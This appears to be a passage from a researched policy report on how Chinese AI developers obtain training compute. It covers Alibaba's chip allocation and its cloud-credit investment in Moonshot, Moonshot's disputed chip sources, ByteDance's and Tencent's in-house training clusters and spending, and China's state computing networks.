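The evidence for inference is more specific. 第一财经's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026) reports that Bailian, the platform through which Alibaba Cloud sells access to models, already runs models on domestic chips. In July 2026 Alibaba Cloud adapted its M890 supernode to run Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the start-up Moonshot AI. 第一财经's *阿里云超节点、千问AI平台和阿里云百炼适配Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the wait for the first token of an answer fell by about 35 per cent in tests. The tests do not show whether M890s could have trained Kimi K3.

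Alibaba also reports that more than 650 outside customers in over 20 industries have used Zhenwu chips through its cloud, and presents this as proof that the chips can handle everything from training to inference. The number of customers is poor evidence that the chips can handle training, because a firm that runs one small model counts as much as one that trains a large model.

### How Alibaba divides scarce chips

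Alibaba does not have enough of the best chips for everyone. 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴CEO吴泳铭：公司绝大部分新增AI芯片供给将以自研平头哥国产芯片为主*, quotes Wu as putting Alibaba's own models first, followed by the needs of important partners. Wu expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips from 2027, and the flagship chips will go first to training large models. Alibaba will also buy other Chinese chips to cover part of its own inference.

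The rule clearly favours Qwen, although Wu called it a relatively balanced approach. Wu did not name the partners or give their share, and ordinary customers have no stated place in the queue for flagship chips. The rule covers new supply, so it does not determine how Alibaba divides the Nvidia chips it already has.

Alibaba's latest accounts show that the cloud division's revenue from outside customers grew by 64 per cent in the September quarter, while its total revenue grew by 53 per cent. Sales to Alibaba's own businesses must therefore have grown more slowly. Alibaba was clearly not reserving all its new capacity for itself. But the figures don't prove that outsiders received more of the new chips, because Alibaba sets its internal prices, its shopping sites also use the cloud, and outside revenue includes computing equipment that Alibaba sells outright.

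Alibaba has good financial reasons to sell cloud capacity to developers whose models compete with Qwen. By its own measure of operating profit, the cloud division made 8.8 billion yuan in the September quarter, while AI Labs and Applications lost 10.5 billion. Wu wants the cloud to earn $100 billion a year from outside customers by 2030, with a profit margin of 20 per cent. Alibaba cannot reach that target if it turns away the developers that need the most capacity.

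### Landlord, investor and rival

Moonshot is the clearest example of this conflict of interest. Alibaba owns shares in the company, supplies it with a cluster and competes with its Kimi models. Alibaba gains as an investor if Kimi succeeds and as a cloud provider if Moonshot rents more chips, but Qwen may lose customers to Kimi. Alibaba can also see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, which could reveal when a rival is preparing a large new model. There is no public evidence that Alibaba has used such information to help Qwen.

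Customer verification doesn't apply when Alibaba trains Qwen on its own machines, because there is no customer to check and no outside provider that could report the run. Moonshot's training on Alibaba's machines is different because Alibaba, as a separate cloud company, can check Moonshot's identity and notice a large run.

The US licensing policy of January 2026 has the same gap. A Chinese company that receives H200s must run know-your-customer checks on anyone who uses them remotely. Alibaba would have to check Moonshot if it rented the chips to Moonshot, but if it used them for Qwen, the only user to check would be Alibaba itself.

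The Chinese government is in a much stronger position, because it could order Alibaba to report large training runs by its own laboratories and by its cloud customers. These reports would cover several leading developers. But Alibaba would be reporting on itself, its competitors and companies in which it owns shares, so the government would need its own way to verify the reports.

Alibaba's published accounts don't show what the Qwen laboratories paid for computing, because they combine all sales between the group's divisions into one figure, which was 18.3 billion yuan for the June quarter of 2026.

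## How do Moonshot and other start-ups get their compute?

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, rents its chips, many of them reportedly from Alibaba, which is one of its largest shareholders and paid for part of its stake with computing time. Moonshot had no hedge fund's cluster to inherit, as DeepSeek did, and no cloud division like Alibaba's. Three former university classmates founded it in March 2023, about eight months before US rules ended unrestricted sales of the H800 to China, so it had little chance of buying thousands of the chips while they were still on sale.

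### How cloud credits pay for shares

Suppose a cloud company invests $100 million in Lantern, the hypothetical developer in Hangzhou, and receives a fifth of its shares. The investment is half cash and half cloud credits.

Lantern can spend the cash on anything, including salaries, data or another company's chips. The credits are a balance with the cloud company, and each hour of chip time reduces it. At $2 per GPU-hour, $50 million buys 25 million GPU-hours, enough to keep about 2,850 chips running for a year.

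The cloud company records the shares as an asset worth $100 million, although it has paid only $50 million in cash. It treats the other $50 million as an advance payment for computing it still has to supply, and counts it as revenue as Lantern uses the machines. By the time the credits run out, it has reported $50 million of sales to a customer that paid with the cloud company's own money. If supplying the computing costs $40 million, the shares cost the cloud company $90 million in all.

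The cloud company's real cost also depends on whether other customers were waiting for the chips. If they were, the company gives up the full $50 million, but if the chips would otherwise have been idle, its extra expense is little more than electricity.

Credits can also inflate a start-up's valuation. Paying $100 million for a fifth of Lantern implies that the whole company is worth $500 million. But if $50 million of that was credits, and Lantern could have rented the same chips elsewhere for $30 million, it received only $80 million in value, which implies that the company is worth $400 million.

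### What Alibaba paid for its share of Moonshot

Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) states that the company invested about $0.8 billion, or 5.9 billion yuan, in Moonshot's preferred stock in the year to March 2024 and received about 36 per cent of Moonshot. The note on Moonshot in the accounts does not divide the sum into cash and credits.

Two people familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that just under half of Alibaba's $800 million investment in Moonshot was cloud credits. The newspaper's report appears in Futu News' *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. Alibaba declined to comment. The investment was part of a $1 billion round in February 2024 that valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion.

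These figures are slightly inconsistent, because $0.8 billion buys only 32 per cent of a company worth $2.5 billion. Alibaba's filing gives a total for the whole year, so Alibaba probably bought some of the shares earlier at a lower price.

Microsoft and Amazon have made similar investments in American developers, but they transfer cash on the understanding that the developer will spend it on their clouds. In Alibaba's deals, according to one of the Financial Times' sources, the money goes into an escrow account and Alibaba can count it as incoming revenue. Under the accounting policies in its annual report, though, Alibaba recognises pay-as-you-go cloud revenue only when the customer uses the services, and spreads subscription revenue evenly over the contract.

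The credits were still large enough to affect Alibaba's results. Its cloud division's revenue grew by only 2.9 billion yuan in the year to March 2024, to 106.4 billion. The credits made up just under half of Alibaba's investment in Moonshot and were worth about the same amount, so they could have produced that much growth if Moonshot had used them all within a single year.

The price in Moonshot's contract is not public. At $2 per GPU-hour, its $400 million in credits would pay for 200 million GPU-hours, enough for roughly 70 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, or to run 10,000 chips for more than two years. At $4 per GPU-hour, the credits would buy half as much.

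### The 20,000 chips from Alibaba

More than two years later, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot had an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips from Alibaba. They said the chips provide a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models. Reuters could not confirm the report (Rooprai, Reuters, 31 July 2026).

The Next Web states that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, its flagship model, on these chips. Rooprai's claim is weaker, since computing power "behind" the models could include inference. The weaker claim is safer until someone publishes more evidence.

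Several of Bloomberg's sources identified the chips as H200s. Alibaba told Reuters that the claim it had supplied H200s to Moonshot was "completely groundless". It did not deny supplying 20,000 chips and declined to say which type.

Moonshot's training capacity depends heavily on which type of Hopper chip it uses. At 35 per cent utilisation, 20,000 H200s working together for 90 days perform about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The same number of H20s perform about 8 × 10^24, less than a sixth as much. A cluster of H200s would be one of the larger known training clusters used by a Chinese developer, while one of H20s would be good for serving users but could train a frontier model only slowly.

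But Alibaba's denial would also be accurate if the chips were H800s rather than H20s. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that Alibaba Cloud had placed large orders for A800s and H800s before Washington restricted them. The H800 is also a Hopper chip and does 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H200, though it has less memory and slower links. With H800s, Moonshot would still have nearly all the training power that Bloomberg's sources described. This would also be the least surprising explanation, because Alibaba could have bought those chips legally.

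The calculation assumes that all 20,000 chips work on a single run, which may be too generous. The network in Alibaba's 2024 conference paper joins about 15,000 GPUs in one block, so 20,000 chips may be spread over several clusters. Moonshot would also need some of the chips to serve its users if it had no others available.

The location of the chips is unclear too. Alibaba has chips in both China and Southeast Asia, and The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes used restricted chips owned by foreign firms abroad and rented that capacity to customers in China. If Alibaba did this for Moonshot, it would itself be renting the chips from a foreign firm. If Alibaba owns the chips, the rental and chip claims hold for this cluster, but the landlord claim does not, because no Western company runs the machines.

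### What the Kimi K3 report leaves out

K3's technical report leaves much of this unsettled. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement of the model on 16 July 2026, promised further details of the architecture, training and evaluations. The 47-page report covers a lot of engineering, as genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* shows. For example, the report explains how Moonshot's engineers created 51.2 million isolated test environments in which the model practised acting on its own.

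But the report doesn't give the number or type of chips used for the main pre-training run, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. It also omits the total number of training tokens and the GPU-hours. Nvidia, which offers K3 on its platform, lists the size of the training data as "Undisclosed".

Moonshot disclosed more about K2, K3's predecessor. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and InfoQ (2025) reports that Moonshot used a cluster of H800s with eight chips in each server. K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's.

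Outsiders can check K3's size but not how much text it was trained on. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes its figures of 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active per token from the configuration that Moonshot released with the model. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2. The table shows how long 20,000 chips at 35 per cent utilisation would take to train K3 on as much text as was used for K2 or for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

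| Assumed training text for K3 | Total computing (FLOP) | With 20,000 H200s or H800s | With 20,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion tokens, as for K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 16 days | 108 days |
| 33 trillion tokens, as for V4-Pro | 2.1 × 10^25 | 35 days | 230 days |

The H20 figures may be somewhat too high, since the chip's memory is fast relative to its computing speed, which should let it run closer to its peak. Even so, Moonshot probably would not have committed its whole supply for so many months, because K3 came out only a year after K2. If Alibaba's chips are H20s, Moonshot probably did most of K3's pre-training elsewhere.

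Tencent's writers guess that Moonshot has resources similar to DeepSeek's: thousands of Hopper-class chips but no large supply of GB200 systems, the Blackwell machines in which 72 chips share very fast links. K3's design gives this guess some support because it limits traffic between chips, as a developer with slow links would want. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called experts, whereas K2 sent each token to 8. To keep traffic from doubling, K3 halves the data it sends to each expert.

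But this is weak evidence, because Nvidia proposed the method and developers with fast links can benefit from it too. The comparison with DeepSeek also looks weaker since November, when Will DePue's study of traces in model parameters matched V4-Pro to the family of machines that Tencent's writers thought DeepSeek lacked. According to Polish press coverage, the study also matched Kimi to Blackwell chips, which would mean that Moonshot had at least some access to hardware newer than the cluster Bloomberg described.

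Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology adviser, had already accused Moonshot of acquiring Blackwell chips illegally, according to The Next Web. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed that the company had access to Blackwells through Southeast Asia, reportedly in Thailand, but did not say whether it rented or bought them.

### A disputed contract in Qingyang

Financing documents that Bloomberg saw and reported on in November 2026 suggest that Moonshot has also looked for Blackwell chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that they describe an August contract to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million).

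The servers belong to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, using a 200 million yuan loan from a Beijing bank. Lingmeixin pledged both the servers and its contract with Moonshot as security. The documents do not show how the drinks company got the servers, and Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained a US export licence.

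Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. Its denial is plausible, because a borrower has a reason to show a bank a well-known tenant. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have corrected an error or hidden a real contract.

Even if the contract is real, it is small. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so 32 of them would have 256 B300s. Their 16-bit computing power would equal that of about 650 H200s, or about 3 per cent of that of 20,000 H200s. Moonshot could use the servers for experiments or post-training, but could not pre-train a model like K3 on them in a reasonable time.

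Bloomberg estimates that the price is about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. The rent comes to about $250,000 per chip, while DePue estimates that a Blackwell costs roughly $70,000 to buy. If a Chinese start-up really agreed to pay that much, credits for a large Hopper cluster at close to normal prices would be a bargain.

Moonshot has kept looking for other suppliers. It reportedly tried to rent chips in Europe from neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in AI chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

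### Zhipu, MiniMax and the other start-ups

Alibaba made similar investments in other start-ups. The Financial Times reported that it took stakes in Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.ai as well as Moonshot, and that Eddie Wu personally oversaw all four investments. Fortune (2024) reports that Alibaba led MiniMax's funding round that year and had earlier joined Tencent in backing Zhipu and Baichuan. The exact share of credits is known only for Moonshot, so the other start-ups may have received a larger or smaller share in cash.

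Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said the company's cloud hosts half of China's generative AI companies. This shows that start-ups commonly rent from Alibaba, but not how many train models there.

Zhipu and MiniMax provide better evidence than Moonshot of what a start-up spends on compute, because both disclosed their spending when they prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. Zhipu's spending is harder to convert into a number of Nvidia chips than MiniMax's, because Zhipu has also trained on Huawei's Ascend chips.

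The research group Epoch AI uses these disclosures to compare each company's spending on research computing with the cost of its final training runs. It uses spending from October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax and from July 2024 to June 2025 for Zhipu. It matches each period to models released one quarter later, because developers pay for a model's research some months before its launch.

The companies reported only the spending side of this comparison. Epoch AI estimates the size of each final run in FLOP and converts it into dollars, which requires assumptions about chips, prices and utilisation. The distinction between research and final runs matters because DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million also leaves out research costs. A start-up that rents must pay for its failed experiments by the hour, whereas DeepSeek could run many of its own on A100s that High-Flyer had bought years earlier.

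A rental bill is also only a rough guide to the number of chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million pays for about 5,700 chips running all year, and at $1 it pays for twice as many. The bill alone does not show whether the start-up used them for one large run or hundreds of small ones.

Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Stan. Its prospectus should show how much it pays for compute and how much of that goes to its largest supplier, although companies often replace suppliers' names with letters.

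### Dependence on a rival, or access that money could not buy?

When Moonshot accepted Alibaba's credits in February 2024, it had few other ways to get a comparable cluster. Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 to China, and Alibaba had stocked up beforehand. A Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times that computing was "more valuable than cash" because a cluster of 10,000 GPUs was so hard to get. Moonshot could not have bought that many chips with $400 million from an ordinary investor.

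Alibaba had reasons to make the offer, too. Its cloud business had grown slowly since 2022, and it wanted to earn money from its chips before newer ones reduced their value. It also stood to gain far more from its shares than from its margin on the credits. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI's $20bn valuation seals one of China's fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026) reports that Moonshot's value had risen to more than $20 billion by May 2026. At $20 billion, even a stake diluted to 20 per cent would be worth $4 billion. Supplying $400 million of credits would earn $80 million at the 20 per cent profit margin that Wu wants from the cloud.

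This gives Alibaba a strong motive to keep Moonshot supplied with chips, and the results suggest that it has. Bloomberg's sources said that Kimi beat Qwen on key performance measures although the two teams had similar training resources, and that this disappointed some Alibaba employees.

Many foreign investors had left Chinese technology, so start-ups relied on domestic internet companies for money. A person with knowledge of the deals told the Financial Times that this weakened the start-ups' position when they negotiated cloud prices. Credits make the problem worse because a start-up can use them with only one supplier. If Alibaba raises its prices, the same credits buy less computing.

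Moonshot now has much more money, having raised over $3.9 billion in the six months to May 2026. The food delivery company Meituan led the latest round, and the state-owned operator China Mobile took part. Fortune (2026) also lists Tencent among its backers. At the $35,000 per chip estimated above for DeepSeek's H800s, 20,000 Hopper chips would cost about $700 million, which Moonshot could afford. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million a year, well above the roughly $200 million in annual recurring revenue it reported in the spring.

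So buying chips would make financial sense for Moonshot, but it has trouble finding them, which keeps it dependent. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new Kimi subscriptions in July because it lacked computing power. Its prices may reflect the same shortage. Fortune reports that K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. K3's price is about 17 times as high, though it uses only about twice as many parameters per token as V4-Pro, the larger V4 model.

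Alibaba's support therefore looks most valuable to Moonshot as a source of compute in 2024, and relying on it has become riskier since. Under Wu's rule, new chips go first to Alibaba's own models and then to important partners, so Moonshot could lose out in a shortage even without any ill will from Alibaba. The new US rule on remote access also makes it harder for Moonshot to use suppliers abroad, which strengthens Alibaba's position in their next negotiation.

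## How do ByteDance and Tencent supply their own training?

Much like Alibaba, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which runs WeChat, buy chips in bulk, run cloud businesses and train their own models. Both also rent capacity abroad. ByteDance's research team, Seed, trains the Seed models and those behind the Doubao chatbot. Its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, sells outside customers computing power and access to these models. Tencent Cloud sells computing power and access to Tencent's Hunyuan models, now called Hy. ByteDance's engineers have published much more about training than Tencent's, but Tencent, as a listed company, has to publish what it spends.

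### Who owns ByteDance's chips?

ByteDance operates the machines it trains on and almost certainly owns the chips, although it may lease some of the buildings. The best evidence comes from its engineers' papers. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a training system that runs "in our datacenters" and states that ByteDance builds and operates several AI clusters. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase about a later system.

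The papers don't identify the subsidiary that holds the chips. ByteDance is private and publishes no accounts that would show which one does, or whether Seed pays Volcano Engine for computing time. The two work closely together, since Jiang and colleagues planned to release parts of Seed's training software on Volcano Engine's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The exact subsidiary makes little difference to the landlord claim, because ByteDance controls both Seed and Volcano Engine.

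### What ByteDance spends on chips

Every figure for ByteDance's spending comes from analysts or unnamed people. The Chinese broker Zheshang Securities estimated the company's 2024 spending. The main source for 2025 is a Financial Times report from December of that year. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) and Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* relay that report. The report also gives a first plan for 2026, which Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) updates.

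| Period | Capital spending (billion yuan) | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 80 | Estimated | Zheshang Securities |
| 2025 | about 150 | Reported | SiliconANGLE |
| 2026, as of December 2025 | 160, including 85 for AI processors | Planned | Pandaily |
| 2026, as of May 2026 | more than 200 | Planned | Feng |

ByteDance has not published an actual figure for any of these years. One of Feng's sources attributed part of the increase in the latest plan to higher memory chip prices, so the plan buys less than it seems to. ByteDance can still afford it. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* puts revenue growth in the first half of 2026 at around 30 per cent. If profit continues at $20 billion per half-year, 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) is roughly three quarters of a year's earnings.

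The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. That number overstates their training capacity because it includes the slower H20 chips.

The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) on AI chips in China and $6.8 billion on capacity abroad that year. ByteDance called the report inaccurate, but no other source gives a detailed split between China and abroad. Under the reported plan, about 60 per cent of the orders in China would go to Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, and the rest to Nvidia. If all the overseas money went on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would receive nearly three quarters of the total.

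Since then, the balance has moved towards Chinese chips, but no source gives percentages. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* reports that ByteDance was expected to buy 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each if the sales won approval. The order would cost about $400 million, or about 3 per cent of the planned budget for AI processors, so it looks more like a trial than a main supply. By May 2026 Beijing had not allowed the imports, and ByteDance had given domestic chips a larger share of its budget.

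AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says ByteDance is moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic chips. The company plans to spend more on chips of its own design and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon. Smaller suppliers may benefit too, and analysts quoted by Liu (2026) in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* thought Iluvatar CoreX was the best placed.

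ByteDance may struggle to get enough of any of these chips. New US rules make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC's and Samsung's factories, and China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, has had trouble expanding output.

### MegaScale: one job on 12,288 GPUs

Jiang and colleagues show that by early 2024 ByteDance could train a single model on thousands of chips at once, which owning the chips does not guarantee. They timed the training of a standard 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs and reached 55.2 per cent utilisation, compared with 41.2 per cent for Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training software. Their figures imply about 176 trillion operations a second per chip, which fits Nvidia's A100 or the A800, its Chinese version with slower links between chips. They confirm that the cluster used Ampere chips, the generation that includes both.

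Much of the gain came from reducing the time chips spent waiting for each other. The engineers divided large calculations into pieces so that a chip could send one result while working on the next. In a smaller test on 256 GPUs, their changes raised utilisation from 47.7 to 65.3 per cent. About half of this increase came from changes to the model's design and the training method rather than from better use of the machines.

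The 175-billion-parameter test measured speed, but a separate production run is better evidence of what ByteDance could do in practice. ByteDance used more than 10,000 GPUs for several weeks to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on several trillion tokens, and had to restart the run over 100 times.

To find faults, a program on each server regularly reports the server's status, error logs and network traffic to a central controller. If a message is missing or contains an error, the controller stops the whole job. Each server then tests its network cards, the links between its own GPUs and its links to neighbouring servers. The controller replaces any server that fails and restarts the job from the last saved copy of the model.

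The engineers also made saving faster. Each GPU copies its data to the server's main memory within seconds and resumes training, while another program moves the copy to permanent storage. During a restart, one GPU reads the data that its group shares and sends it to the others, because thousands of GPUs reading at once would overload the storage.

The system found and fixed over 90 per cent of faults automatically. Detection and testing took less than ten minutes on average, and the job caught up with its earlier progress within another 15 minutes. Even 100 restarts at 25 minutes each would take less than two days in total.

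Slow machines were harder to catch because they passed the tests but delayed the rest. The engineers measured how long each machine took to do the same work and found that about 0.5 per cent were substantially slower. Removing them raised utilisation by about 0.7 percentage points.

Ten thousand A100s running for four weeks at 50 per cent utilisation, with a tenth of the time lost, perform about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's training run used about the same amount of compute, and Jiang and colleagues published their paper ten months before V3 came out. Although ByteDance needed American chips, it therefore did not need a Western cloud company's engineers to run a job of that size.

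### What later Seed papers add

ByteDance was already building Hopper clusters when the MegaScale paper appeared. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes two production jobs on a cluster of 9,600 Hopper GPUs. One trained a model of over 70 billion parameters for three months, and the other a model of over 200 billion for one month. The chips have 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the H20 and the H200 and points to the H800 or H100. ByteDance could legally buy H800s in China until autumn 2023, but the paper does not give the cluster's location.

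These chips have about two and a half times the peak speed of MegaScale's 12,288 Ampere GPUs. In three months at 35 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times V3's total. The three-month job was probably smaller, because that much compute would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on almost 60 trillion tokens.

Up to 97 per cent of the time in these jobs was productive, compared with over 90 per cent for MegaScale. On a 90-day run, the difference could save about six days. The engineers achieved this partly by keeping tested spare machines ready and removing suspect machines before finding the exact fault. They might remove a group of eight when only one or two were faulty, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a long investigation would waste more computing time.

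Wan and colleagues also report that training jobs at ByteDance commonly use around 10,000 GPUs, which is better evidence of the company's usual scale than a single record run.

The other papers deal with changes in the models themselves. Jin and colleagues built a system for training models that send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's do. In one such model, communication between chips took 32 per cent of training time. The system trained a 352-billion-parameter model on 1,440 Hopper GPUs 1.88 times as efficiently as Megatron-LM.

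*MegaScale-Omni* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training models on images, sound and text together, where the amount of work for each chip keeps changing. The researchers report that most of ByteDance's large training jobs of this kind use the system, on thousands of GPUs. So ByteDance was still running its training in-house in 2026, but none of these papers covers a cluster of Blackwell chips or a large run on Chinese chips.

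### What Tencent discloses

Tencent's actual capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, up from 13.0 billion a year earlier, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). The total for the first nine months was 166.2 billion yuan, which includes land and offices as well as computing equipment.

Tencent also pays for a lot of computing in advance. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on the November earnings call, puts Tencent's free cash flow for the quarter at minus 69.1 billion yuan, or plus 16.9 billion without prepayments. Prepayments were therefore about 86 billion yuan, more than all its capital spending. Tencent counts them as operating payments rather than equipment purchases, so a large part probably goes to renting capacity from others, although Tencent also rents out its own.

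For years, Tencent told investors that it had enough chips. Its president, Martin Lau, said in November 2023 that its stock would last for at least a couple more generations of Hunyuan, and in May 2025 that it could train a few more generations of models. He was less confident after the new US rule on remote access in November 2026. Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026) reports Lau saying that Chinese companies now have fewer opportunities to rent or build advanced computing abroad, and that Tencent's next model may take longer.

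Lau expects Chinese suppliers to catch up eventually, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). They can already meet Tencent's inference needs. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said a surprisingly small number of Chinese chips could run inference efficiently.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to a source cited by AsiaOne. It may now shift as much as half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. Huawei is the largest of these suppliers, and Tencent may also buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs.

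Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent's management expects total spending to stay near its peak next year, while one of AsiaOne's unnamed sources expects it to fall. A fall is plausible because Tencent may not be able to get all the chips it has budgeted for.

Tencent discloses little about the training itself. On the call, it did not give the number or type of chips, or the GPU-hours. After rebuilding its infrastructure in February 2026, it released a preview of Hy3 in April and the full model in July, then a preview of Hy4 in August and the full model in November. An earlier model, Hunyuan-Large, used 52 billion parameters per token and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, two thirds of V3's total.

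### Why there is no landlord to question

As with Alibaba and Qwen, checks on cloud customers do not reveal the training of Doubao or Hy. These checks can cover even less of a company's computing when it moves chips from its customers to its own laboratory.

Suppose Volcano Engine has 20,000 chips and rents half of them to Lantern, the hypothetical developer in Hangzhou, while Seed uses the other half. A rule that requires cloud companies to identify their large customers would make Volcano Engine report Lantern but not Seed. If Lantern then left and Seed took over its chips, Volcano Engine would have no large customer to report, even though ByteDance would be training on twice as many chips.

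Companies do move capacity between their own work and their customers'. In the June quarter, Tencent's managers said that they could resell prepaid computing at a profit of more than 30 per cent but would not. By the next quarter they had changed their minds, and Tencent reported in its results announcement that it had assigned more capacity to customers. Revenue from renting out GPUs rose by over 30 per cent in three months. Tencent could later take this capacity back to train Hy without any outside company's approval, subject to its customers' contracts.

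A chipmaker knows how many chips it delivered to ByteDance or Tencent, and the owner of a leased building can measure how much power the chips use. But neither would know whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions, so a government that wanted to know would have to ask the companies directly.

Tencent's rented capacity differs because another company runs the machines and can check who is using them. However, Mitchell said that Tencent was leaving some of its prepaid computing contracts because of the recent changes.

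## What do China's state computing networks contribute?

Chinese governments and state-owned companies have built a lot of computing capacity. State telecom operators run large clusters, cities run smaller centres, and supercomputing centres serve scientists. A developer without its own cluster could in principle train there instead of renting from Alibaba or going abroad. The official capacity figures are very large, but they combine machines with very different owners and uses.

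### From regional hubs to a national network

Since 2022 a national programme called "East Data, West Computing" has steered new data centres towards eight regional hubs with ten large data-centre clusters. Most of the demand is on the coast, while land and electricity are cheaper inland. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) compares the programme with earlier Chinese projects that moved water, electricity and gas across the country. China Daily's *Western regions to gain computing power* reported an expected investment of 400 billion yuan a year. The programme began months before ChatGPT came out, and it was designed for poorer regions to store and process data from richer ones, not for training frontier models.

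In 2023 the government added a plan for a unified national computing network, which would let customers find and rent spare capacity wherever it is. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), an action plan for linking computing centres, calls for connecting the leading providers' public capacity by 2026 and for nearly all public capacity in the country to follow common standards by 2028.

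*China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that a top-level decision in April 2026 put the network on a par with the water system and the power grid. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the ministry's target for 2030 is more than four times the mid-2026 computing capacity.

Some data centres in the hubs, and the machines in them, belong to private companies that benefit from the state's planning of power and networks. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. DeepSeek plans to build its one-gigawatt site there.

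### Who runs the state's machines?

The three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, run the largest state clusters. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the state think tank CAICT, puts China Mobile's cluster in Harbin at 6.93 EFLOPS (6.93 × 10^18 operations a second) and calls it the largest single cluster of any telecom operator in the world. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster is equivalent to about 7,000 Nvidia H200s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks, so in theory it is big enough to train a frontier model.

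City governments and local state companies run most of the "intelligent computing centres", the official term for data centres built around AI chips. China had 60 such centres by the end of 2023, according to CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025). They are usually much smaller than the telecom clusters. Wuhan's centre, which opened in May 2021, has reached 0.4 EFLOPS, and would take two years to complete the training run that takes Harbin six weeks.

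Supercomputing centres mainly run scientific simulations, which need 64-bit arithmetic. Model training uses 16 bits or fewer, so a supercomputer's official speed is a poor guide to how fast it could train a model. Shenzhen set separate targets for 2025, according to Shanghai Securities News: 14 EFLOPS of general computing at 32 bits, 25 EFLOPS of AI computing at 16 bits and 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing at 64 bits. These targets can't be meaningfully added together because each is measured at a different precision.

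### Why the national total does not show the size of a training run

Xinhua's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026) reports that China had 2,450 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at 16-bit precision at the end of July 2026, equivalent to about 2.5 million H200s. If all this capacity could work on one job at 40 per cent utilisation, it would finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in under three hours.

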